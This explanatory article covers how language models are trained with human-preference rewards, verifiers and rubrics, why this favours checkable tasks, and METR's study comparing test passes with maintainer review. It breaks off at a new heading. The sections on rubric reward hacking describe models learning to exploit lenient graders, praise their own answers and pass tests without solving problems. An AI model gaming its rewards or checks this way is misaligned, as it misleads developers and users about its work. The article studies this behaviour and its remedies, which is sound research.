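# Why AI systems do well on structured, measurable tasks and less well at judgement, empathy and knowing their own limits

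## How language models are trained, and which tasks give them clear feedback

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and so do "agents", which companies give tools, files and some freedom to act. Some of their tasks resemble exam questions, such as proving a theorem or fixing a bug. Others are closer to the work of a family doctor or shop manager, where much of the job is finding out what the problem is.

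People who use language models for both exam-like tasks and tasks that need judgement or empathy often get the impression that the models are excellent at exam-like work, sometimes better than a specialist, but inconsistent at the rest. A model may miss what a customer really wanted, or carry on confidently where a person would have asked for help. Researchers can test whether this impression is right, and for which tasks. The best-known explanation for it starts with training, particularly on tasks where a computer can easily check a model's answers and give it feedback millions of times.

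### The terms

A structured task, such as splitting a restaurant bill, has a stated goal, complete inputs and an agreed way to tell success from failure. In an open-ended task, somebody has to work out the goal, the relevant facts or the standard of success along the way. Planning a father's seventieth birthday is open-ended because he may not want a party, and the guests may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. Most real jobs mix the two. Planning the birthday includes structured tasks such as booking the table, along with open-ended ones such as deciding whether to invite the uncle he fell out with.

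That decision about the uncle takes judgement, which here means deciding what to do in a particular situation by weighing considerations that no explicit rule ranks. In this case, those considerations include the father's comfort and the chance of a reconciliation.

Expressed empathy is language that readers take to show understanding and care, whether or not the writer feels them. For example, a stranger's condolence letter can express plenty of empathy while a grieving brother's two-line text message expresses none. This definition is convenient because readers can rate the words, while nobody can yet rate any feeling behind them.

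The limit of a system's competence is the point beyond which its answers are too unreliable to use. For example, a pharmacist willing to recommend a cough syrup reaches this limit on hearing that the customer has been coughing up blood, and sends the customer to a doctor. Handling the limit well requires both noticing it and acting on it. An AI system can abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer by saying "I don't know", asking a question or referring the matter on, or it can hand over the case to a person.

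Researchers often study how well a model can predict its own failures by asking it for the probability that it will succeed at each task. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match the actual success rates. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the tasks that will succeed than to those that will fail. A weather forecaster in a town where it rains three days in ten could announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

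### From predicting text to pleasing a reader

Training begins with pretraining, for which engineers collect an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more likely. It repeats this for each token that follows. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that these came from web pages and e-books and included a substantial amount of mathematics and code.

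Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and abilities, but it doesn't reward the model for being useful. A web page that opens with a question may well continue with three more, so a model trained to predict web text may respond to a question in the same way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe this as a mismatch between the objective of predicting web text and that of following instructions helpfully and safely. Their remedy, developed at OpenAI, was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

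OpenAI hired 40 contractors to help train GPT-3 in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The reward model scores a whole response. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to favour answers that scored well.

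Contractors preferred the resulting model to plain GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. But Ouyang and colleagues note that the reward model captured the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Its score is a proxy measure, a quantity that someone measures or optimises in place of the thing they want. In this case, approval stands in for help. They also report that the same models could still fail to notice that an instruction rested on a false premise.

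### From pleasing a reader to passing a check

For some tasks, a verifier can replace the reward model. A verifier is a program or procedure that checks an output automatically, such as a unit test for software or an answer key for mathematics. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a verifier to supply the reward.

DeepSeek-AI skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning and trained its V3 base model with reinforcement learning alone, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. In mathematics, the model had to give its final answer in a fixed format so that a simple rule could compare it with the correct one. In competition programming, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. A second reward, with the same weight, went to attempts that put their reasoning between the required markers, regardless of what the reasoning said. Each training step used 32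 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant.

The team kept reward models out of this part of the training because they had seen reward hacking in earlier large-scale work, where the language model finds shortcuts that raise its score without improving its answers. An answer key leaves far less room for such shortcuts.

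Those results, from January 2025, are now old, but the method spread quickly. Andrej Karpathy (2025), who co-founded OpenAI and later worked on Tesla's Autopilot, named RLVR in *2025 LLM Year in Review* as the major new stage that laboratories added to their training that year.

### Three right answers out of eight

The arithmetic in one step of this training is simple enough to do by hand. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It scores each attempt at a problem relative to the model's other attempts at the same problem.

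Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right three times. The verifier gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong attempt 0, so the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for every attempt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The standard deviation of three ones and five zeros is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. A correct attempt therefore gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about −0.77. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by seven where this calculation divides by eight, gives +1.21 and −0.72. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

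The training program then makes the three successful attempts more probable and the five failures less probable, in proportion to those numbers. It limits the size of each update and penalizes large departures from an earlier copy of the model. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too. Such accidents average out only over many attempts.

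When rewards are all 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on the share of correct attempts, which *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) calls *q*. A correct attempt gets √((1 − *q*)/*q*) and a wrong one gets −√(*q*/(1 − *q*)). With one success in eight, the correct attempt gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each, so a rare success has a strong influence on training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

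The model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. In this kind of training, the model can therefore learn only from problems it already solves some of the time. DeepSeek-AI suggests that pretraining helps here, because all the mathematics and code in the pretraining text let the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

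An older result is consistent with this. *DeepSeekMath* compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the most common answer among many samples was right more often, but the chance that at least one sample was right did not improve. Training seemed to have made the model more reliable at things it could already do. The result comes from one small model in 2024, and the paper suggests that the narrow set of training questions may partly explain it.

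### Who could mark a piece of advice?

A 38-year-old woman with a steady job in a hospital's accounts department writes to a model for advice. Her brother wants her to put her savings into his restaurant and run it with him, and she asks what she should do. If the model writes eight replies, it is not clear which of them should get a 1, as it was with the mathematics problem.

She could rate the replies herself in seconds, but her ratings would measure how each reply struck her on the day she read it. She may well give a higher rating when she is told the plan is brave than when she is asked to show the lease.

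Waiting to see what happens would be a slow and unreliable way to judge the advice. The restaurant will need a few years to fail or thrive, and the result will also depend on the local economy and her brother's health, so good advice sometimes turns out badly. She can follow only one course of action, so no one will see how a different reply would have turned out.

A panel of experienced advisers would be a better marker than either, but panels are slow and expensive, and their members disagree. Human marking is unreliable even in mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* reports that roughly 20% of the labels are wrong in a well-known dataset of solution steps that trained annotators had carefully marked. The error rate for career advice is probably no lower, and people would probably disagree about how to measure it.

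Laboratories that need a reward at scale use another model to provide it. To make R1 a pleasant general assistant as well as a problem-solver, DeepSeek-AI built 66,000 preference pairs, each a question with two candidate answers. The team used DeepSeek-V3 instead of new human judgements to compare each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It then trained a reward model on those pairs and used it for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use risked reward hacking.

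The model's chat benchmark scores still rose sharply over that final stage, from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, while its mathematics and coding scores mostly rose less. So a reward model can change how a model behaves in conversation. But a language model also marks the answers on both benchmarks, and DeepSeek had generated its preference pairs with ArenaHard's own prompt format. Some of the gain may be real improvement and some may be a closer fit to what a machine judge scores highly, and the scores don't show how much comes from each.

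DeepSeek lists among its limitations that a reliable reward is hard to build for writing. Researchers are still working on this problem. *RRC* (2026), for example, studies how to better turn a reward model's output into a training signal for open-ended conversation, where rules cannot supply one.

### The verifiability thesis

The contrast between the mathematics problem and the letter is central to what can be called the verifiability thesis. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) observes that many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can invent a diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it helps people takes years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will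 solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

Wei breaks verifiability into five properties. The table sets them against a competition mathematics problem and the letter about the restaurant.

| Wei's property | Competition problem | Advice on the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Advisers differ, and she may change her own mind later |
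| Fast to verify: a few seconds per solution | Yes, with an answer key | Years, if the outcome is the test |
| Scalable: many checks at once | Yes | Only if a model does the marking |
| Low noise: the check tracks real quality closely | Mostly; faulty reasoning can still reach the right number | Luck and other people's choices get in the way |
| Continuous reward: easy to rank many solutions by quality | No, an answer is right or wrong | People can rank replies, though not all in the same order |

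The last row fits a simple reading of the law a little awkwardly, since advice does no worse on it than mathematics. Wei answers that averaging right-or-wrong results over many problems still gives a graded score. He also stresses that people can make a task more verifiable by doing work beforehand, such as writing the answer key or the test cases.

Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, reached much the same view that November from a practitioner's perspective. He argues that older software automates tasks that programmers can specify, while neural networks automate tasks whose results can be verified, because a model can practise them. The practice environment must be resettable (a new attempt can start from scratch), efficient (the model can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Writing the letter meets none of these conditions unless something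 else stands in for the woman and her life. Karpathy expects progress to be slower on creative and strategic tasks, and on those that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. A model has to learn these by imitation or rely on skill carried over from other training. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests this carry-over experimentally.

A task can be verifiable even if the check doesn't measure what people want. His list of verifiable things includes the amount of time people spend watching videos. A computer can measure this perfectly, and a system can learn to maximise it, but that is not the same as giving people something worth watching.

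In April 2026, after a talk at an event held by the venture-capital firm Sequoia, Karpathy added economics as a second factor. He argues that expected revenue shapes what laboratories put into their reinforcement learning, and that models do well on tasks included in that training but struggle with others (Karpathy, 2026). His example from the talk is chess, which improved a great deal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in his view because somebody at OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which he had a language model prepare from the recording, reduces the idea to a rough product of verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. He also says he is not fully satisfied with this account.

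In 2026 he reported that, since December 2025, coding agents had begun to return large pieces of work that he no longer had to correct. By April he was describing models that could restructure a 100,000-line code base coherently or find previously unknown security holes. But he found the code that the same models wrote bloated and brittle. One agent matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, although people often use different addresses for the two. He suspects that training includes no reward for taste, or not a good enough one, and sees no fundamental obstacle to adding it. He thinks a panel of model judges might provide a reasonable reward even for writing. These are one very experienced user's observations, not measurements, but they suggest that only some aspects of programming can be checked.

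The thesis is plausible, and the eight attempts show that the mechanism behind it is real, but the evidence that it is a general law is weaker. Wei points out that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade were easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them, but he adds that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. We therefore have many records of models improving on verifiable tasks and very few measurements of their performance on unverifiable ones. Karpathy's second factor makes the account more realistic but also harder to refute, because one can always attribute a weak result on a verifiable task to the laboratories' lack of interest.

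### Other explanations for the same failures

Karpathy's favourite example of a silly mistake leaves a lot of room for other explanations. Someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Karpathy says leading models may recommend walking because it is so close.

According to the verifiability thesis, the model fails on questions like these because it had no practice on them. Another possible cause is missing information. That is implausible for the car wash question, which contains everything needed to answer it, but much more plausible for an assistant that has to decide on a refund without knowing what a colleague promised on the phone. If missing information is the cause, the same model should do about as well as a person when given the full file.

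Or the training may have used a poor proxy measure, such as the approval of a hurried rater, who might accept advice to take a short walk because it sounds sensible and healthy. The verifiability thesis predicts slow improvement on tasks without clear feedback. With a bad proxy, a model can instead change quickly in the wrong direction, so that its scores rise but its help gets no better.

Some of the fault may also lie with the tests. People share the trick question that a model failed and forget the twenty that it passed. More formal tests may prevent the model from asking a follow-up question that any professional would ask, or may give a point for a lucky guess and none for an honest "I don't know". If the test is at fault, fixing it should change the result without any change to the model.

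Finally, a model may have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. A model that recommends walking to a car wash would very probably say, if asked directly, that the car has to be there to get washed. More facts or a better test of them would not help here. The sign of this problem would be a model that states the right consideration when asked but leaves it out when deciding.

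## A training experiment: what practice on checkable answers does for open conversation

If the verifiability thesis is right, practice on problems with an answer key should help much less with a letter about a brother's restaurant than with mathematics. Existing models are a poor test of this, because RLVR and RLHF usually differ in both the prompts and the source of the reward. If a model trained with RLHF is better at conversation, either difference could be responsible.

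*Where and What to Reward?*, by Shangjian Yin and three colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, varies the prompts and the reward separately and keeps the rest of the training the same.

### One model, several kinds of practice

The main experiments start from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that has been pretrained but not trained as an assistant. The team drew prompts from three pools: competition mathematics, mixed-subject questions with known answers (mostly science and engineering), and chat. In a typical chat prompt, a user asks for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

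The reward came either from a verifier or from a reward model, which worked without an answer key. Each run went through 5,000 prompts 15 times with the same optimiser and took about three hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. No run combined the verifier with the chat prompts, because a question such as where to stay in Hong Kong has no answer key.

Three of the team's benchmarks matter most here. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and the score is the percentage the model gets right. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 general instructions. A judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, after a statistical correction for the advantage that longer answers tend to have. Arena-Hard works similarly, but it has 500 prompts and compares the answers with those of an older version of GPT-4.

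| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics prompts, verifier (Math-RLVR) | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model (Math-RM) | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model (Chat-RM) | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

### What carried over, and in which direction

Practice on mathematics improved conversation a good deal. Math-RLVR achieved a little under half of Chat-RM's gain on AlpacaEval and about 70% of its gain on Arena-Hard, without training on any chat prompts. But the improvement soon levelled off. Its AlpacaEval score was 27.2 after five passes through the prompts, 29.7 after ten and 29.9 after fifteen, while Chat-RM's rose from 42.4 to 45.1 to 61.2. Training on many more checkable questions doesn't seem to raise the limit either. General-Reasoner-4B, a model of the same size that another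 team trained with a verifier on 230,000 questions from many subjects, scores 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

The transfer in the other direction is more surprising, because only 4.4% of Chat-RM's prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, yet it finished just three problems behind Math-RLVR on MATH500. The team found that most of the gain came from better reasoning, not from learning to present answers in the required format. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of the problems to 20.0%, almost the same as with Math-RLVR (19.6%). Math-RLVR kept a small lead on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with 14.3% against 11.7%, averaged over three years' papers.

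The third row of the table shows that the reward alone doesn't explain the difference in conversation. Replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score by only 4.4 points when the team trained on the mathematics prompts, but by 12.7 points when it trained on the mixed-subject questions. The team argues that the choice of reward matters when good responses can differ in more than their final answer, which competition problems rarely allow.

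Developers can combine the two kinds of practice. A model trained first on mathematics with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than either kind of training achieved alone, though it scored only 48.8 on AlpacaEval. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of methods for grading open-ended work, describes a similar finding, in which a mixture of verifiable and model-graded rewards did better than either alone.

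### What this does to the verifiability thesis

If the thesis is right, we should expect this early plateau. A verifier rewards a correct final answer, and once a model has learned whatever else it can from that practice, more practice adds little to the qualities people notice when talking to it.

The mathematics result fits the thesis less well. If models owed their mathematical skill to verifiers, Chat-RM should have been far behind in mathematics. Most likely, this small model had already learned most of the mathematics it could do in pretraining, and almost any sensible reward would bring it out. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4.

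On this reading, verifiers could still matter more in longer training. The Riverside runs lasted 60 iterations, compared with more than 10,000 for DeepSeek's far larger model. A verifier may give better results only after a model has made the easy improvements. The verifier's small lead on the examination problems hints at this, but the runs were too short to tell.

The results bear on whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or only makes old ones more reliable. After training with the verifier, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts solved an exam problem rose from 33.3% to 38.9%, whereas *DeepSeekMath* had found no such improvement. But on the 2026 exam alone, the untrained model solved two more of the thirty problems than the trained one, so the question is still open.

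The thesis also predicts slow progress where nobody can check the answers, but the conversation scores rose faster than anything else in the experiment. A defender of Wei's law could reply that a reward model meets three of his five conditions (speed, scale and graded scores) and lacks only agreement on which answers are good and a close link between score and real quality. The scores would then have risen because a computer could calculate them quickly and in large numbers. That explanation makes the result consistent with the law, but it leaves open whether the people asking the questions would get better help.

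### How much of the conversation gain is real?

Another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, compared these conversations and picked the winners. No person rated them, so "open-ended quality" is itself a proxy measure. The model's choices may also reflect many of the same preferences as the reward model's scores, including superficial ones.

Chat-RM stays far ahead on both benchmarks after correcting for the length of its answers. On AlpacaEval, its median answer had 729 tokens, compared with about 440 for the models trained with a verifier. The benchmark's length correction lowers Chat-RM's win rate from 68.8% to 61.2%. For Arena-Hard, the team also used "style control", a statistical method that estimates how much length and formatting influence the judge and removes that influence. Chat-RM fell from 79.4 to 77.0 and Math-RLVR from 64.2 to 62.8, so the gap narrowed only from 15.2 to 14.2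 points.

Changing the judge made more difference. When Gemini 3.8 Flash marked the same AlpacaEval answers, Chat-RM scored 21.9 and Math-RLVR 8.9. Chat-RM still led, but by 13 points instead of 31. The advantage of chat training therefore seems reliable, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

Part of the gain from mathematics practice, from 26.5 to 64.2, may simply come from learning to answer the question and then stop. A base model often doesn't behave like an assistant, and 25.6% of Qwen3-4B-Base's answers on Arena-Hard ran on until they hit the 4,096-token limit. After Math-RLVR, only 3.2% did.

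The team's test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained as an assistant, supports this suspicion. Mathematics practice with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2, while chat practice with the reward model raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. This is only one model, and the mathematics practice hardly improved its mathematics either. But commercial assistants have also had a lot of assistant training, so the Llama result is probably the better guide to how extra mathematics practice would affect their conversation.

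The largest model in the experiment, with 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. It scored 35.6 on AlpacaEval after training on mathematics with a verifier and 63.6 after training on chat with the reward model. Every test allowed only one reply, so a model that asked the woman in the accounts department for the lease would never get to read it, and the judge would compare its question with another model's finished advice. Neither conversation benchmark was designed to test whether a model hands over a case when it should.

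The models also answered without extended reasoning, the long written working that current systems often produce before they reply. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested what this reasoning adds. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on about 7,500 real user requests, with a reward model scoring only the final response. They compared each model with a version trained the same way but without the written reasoning. The reasoning versions gained roughly 3 to 8 points on average over three chat benchmarks. The largest gain was in a Llama model, from 35.8 to 44.0. Some reasoning versions did worse on other tests, including one that fell from 72.8 to 67.3 on a test of general knowledge.

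So reasoning can help with open-ended requests if the reward covers them. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested several reasoning models that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics. These trailed by 10 to 25 points on average in chat and creative writing. Because their training data also differed, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. The Riverside design avoids that problem, and the two sets of results agree.

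### Giving open-ended tasks an answer key

One way to get a verifier's clear feedback on open-ended tasks is to turn them into multiple-choice questions. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, took about 20,000 prompts from existing collections, each with one preferred and one rejected response. They shuffled the order of each pair and asked the model which response was better. A verifier could then check whether the model's answer, A or B, matched the preferred response.

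Training on these questions alone made the model's replies much shorter, presumably because it was practising judging answers but not writing them. The team therefore mixed in a small amount of ordinary training with a reward model. With this mixture, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.8 over seven benchmarks of chat, writing and instruction-following, compared with 37.5 after reward-model training alone. The extra preference data doesn't seem to explain the gain, since a standard method that learns directly from the same pairs reached only 33.8. The advantage shrank to half a point on a model without built-in reasoning.

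The answer key is fixed, which makes it hard to cheat, but it records which of two responses a person or model rated higher in the original data. If the higher-rated response was the flattering one, the verifier will mark it as correct.

Another approach is to write down what a good answer should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a team at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, gave each question its own rubric, a list of 7 to 20 criteria with weights. A language model wrote the rubrics from reference answers. A second model then graded each response, and in the simplest version the reward is the weighted share of criteria that it satisfied:

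$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *c* is 1 if the response meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the criterion's weight, which is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. An ordinary verifier is a rubric with a single criterion.

One published example is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. Suppose a response applies the formula correctly, uses the patient's data and then recommends all 780 at once. Even a strict grader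 would give it credit for the formula (1.0) and the patient's data (0.7), so its reward would be 1.7/5.3, or about 0.32, though a doctor would probably give it nothing. The training algorithm compares attempts at the same question, so it would reinforce this response if the other attempts scored lower.

Rubrics nevertheless worked better than asking a grader for an overall impression. Gunjal and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which physicians wrote the marking criteria. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 23.9% after training on a grader's marks out of ten. It scored 31.7% when the grader also had a reference answer, and 35.9% when the grader had a rubric to guide its overall mark. The score fell to 32.0% when a model had written the rubrics without a reference answer, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the expert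 knowledge in the reference.

### How models game a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade responses both during training and in their main evaluation, so a model that had learned to exploit this grader's mistakes would also have scored well on the test. Some of the same researchers studied this problem a year later in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and had three leading models from different companies check GPT-4o-mini's grades.

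The reward rose steeply, but the checkers' scores soon stopped improving. At regular intervals, the team looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly graded as met. On the medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. The grader often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or only implied the claim it needed to make. In other cases it accepted an answer that was merely on the right topic. With a stronger grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

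Better grading didn't solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong grader and asked the three checkers to compare its answers with those from before training. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model had gained about one point for completeness but lost nearly three for conciseness and almost one for factual correctness.

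The rubrics may explain why. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The model's answers grew longer over training and made more claims, including more false ones. The team calls this evidence correlational, and it also relied on models for its final verdict. There is some contrary evidence, as the model's HealthBench score kept rising throughout training with the strong grader, but about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench also rewards the presence of content.

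Gaming is easier to see when the grader's weakness is known in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a weakness by adding a bonus to the grade whenever a response had a certain irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. They tried four such features on two datasets, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The reward kept rising while the grade without the bonus stalled or fell. With the self-praise bonus, the model's HealthBench score ended at 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

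One of these results also bears on the conversation scores in the Riverside experiment. A model that had learned to praise itself while training on an instruction-following dataset fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a test of following instructions. Yet its Arena-Hard score was 10.5, slightly higher than before training (10.3) and higher than that of the model with the honest grader (8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge happens to reward the same habits, although self-praise learned on the medical data did lower the Arena-Hard score. A judge model can therefore miss a serious loss of ability, and correcting for length and formatting would not necessarily reveal it.

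Models also learn to praise their own answers without a planted bonus. *OPD Before RL* (2026) picked out training responses that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, and had a model grade them again with instructions not to reward such claims. The mean score dropped from 0.83 to 0.42. Some of that drop may be due to stricter grading overall, because the second grader also had to quote supporting text for its marks.

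Most of the proposed remedies vary the rubric during training or improve it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubrics and repairs them before training starts. Developers can also stop training early. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how closely a model's normal answers resemble those it gives with the rubric in its instructions. This measure stopped improving at about the time real quality did, while the weak grader's reward kept rising.

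It is difficult to write good criteria for what an answer must avoid. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all of these "pitfall" criteria from their rubrics, the model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that the model writing the rubrics was poor at anticipating another model's mistakes, and that anticipating them may take a human expert.

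## Code that passes its tests and is still turned down by reviewers

Programmers have long written tests to catch mistakes in each other's code, and laboratories now use the same kind of test as a verifier to reward language models in training. But passing the tests is a proxy measure too, because people also want code that they can understand and change years later. Software offers an unusually good chance to check how well the proxy works, because the people who run a project can read code that has passed its tests and decide whether they would accept it.

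### What a test checks and what a maintainer decides

A unit test runs one small piece of a program and compares the result with the one the programmer expects. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gives an example in its *Research Update* (2025). It comes from stdlib-js, a large open-source JavaScript library, which needed a function that cuts a section out of a piece of text without splitting an emoji in half. One test runs the function on a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand, with instructions to return only the second emoji, and passes if the function returns the pizza.

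Benchmarks for coding agents reuse such tests. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. Epoch AI, a research institute, explains that the model receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a change that solves the problem. Two sets of tests then grade the change. One set fails on the old code and should now pass, which indicates that the problem is gone. The other set already passed and should still pass, which indicates that the change hasn't broken anything those tests cover.

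An open-source project also has maintainers, who decide what goes into it. Anyone can propose a change by opening a "pull request", and a maintainer either merges it or asks for revisions. The maintainer considers whether the change works, but also whether it follows the project's conventions, duplicates existing code, or will confuse the next person who edits it. The tests usually cover whether it works and very little of the rest.

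### Four maintainers and 296 changes

In March 2026, METR published a study that compared the two standards directly. It paid four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. Five models wrote the changes. The oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

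The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, where they normally do this work, and METR didn't tell them which ones came from a model. For the main comparison, METR used only changes that had passed the tests and counted all the others as rejected. To check that this was fair, it had the maintainers look at some failed changes for 27 tasks, and they found a valid change for only one of those tasks.

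Maintainers' decisions depend partly on taste, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treats 68% as the practical maximum and divides each model's result by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. METR doesn't adjust the test scores, since every human-written change passes the tests. If the same model passed the tests on 74% of the tasks, the gap between its test score and its adjusted score would be 24 percentage points.

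After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, the average gap in the study between passing the tests and passing review was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, it was 34.9 points. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so a lot depends on whose standard the code has to meet. Only one maintainer reviewed for pytest, so the project's standards can't be separated from that person's own.

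METR also estimated how long a task could be, in human working time, before Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant approval by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others solved the problem but broke something else, and some passed the tests without solving the problem at all. Rejections of this last kind have little to do with taste, because a more thorough test would have caught the fault.

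The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many more changes passed the tests and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

If the verifiability thesis is right, models should improve faster on the tests than on the maintainers' standard. METR found some evidence of this, which it calls weak. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error is 5.5, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 20 and include zero. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available on their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, merge decisions improved faster than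 test scores.

METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. The 47 human-written changes had already been revised this way, so the study doesn't compare people and models on equal terms. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems with quality and conventions. It also notes that the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was no longer current when the study appeared.

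### None of fifteen

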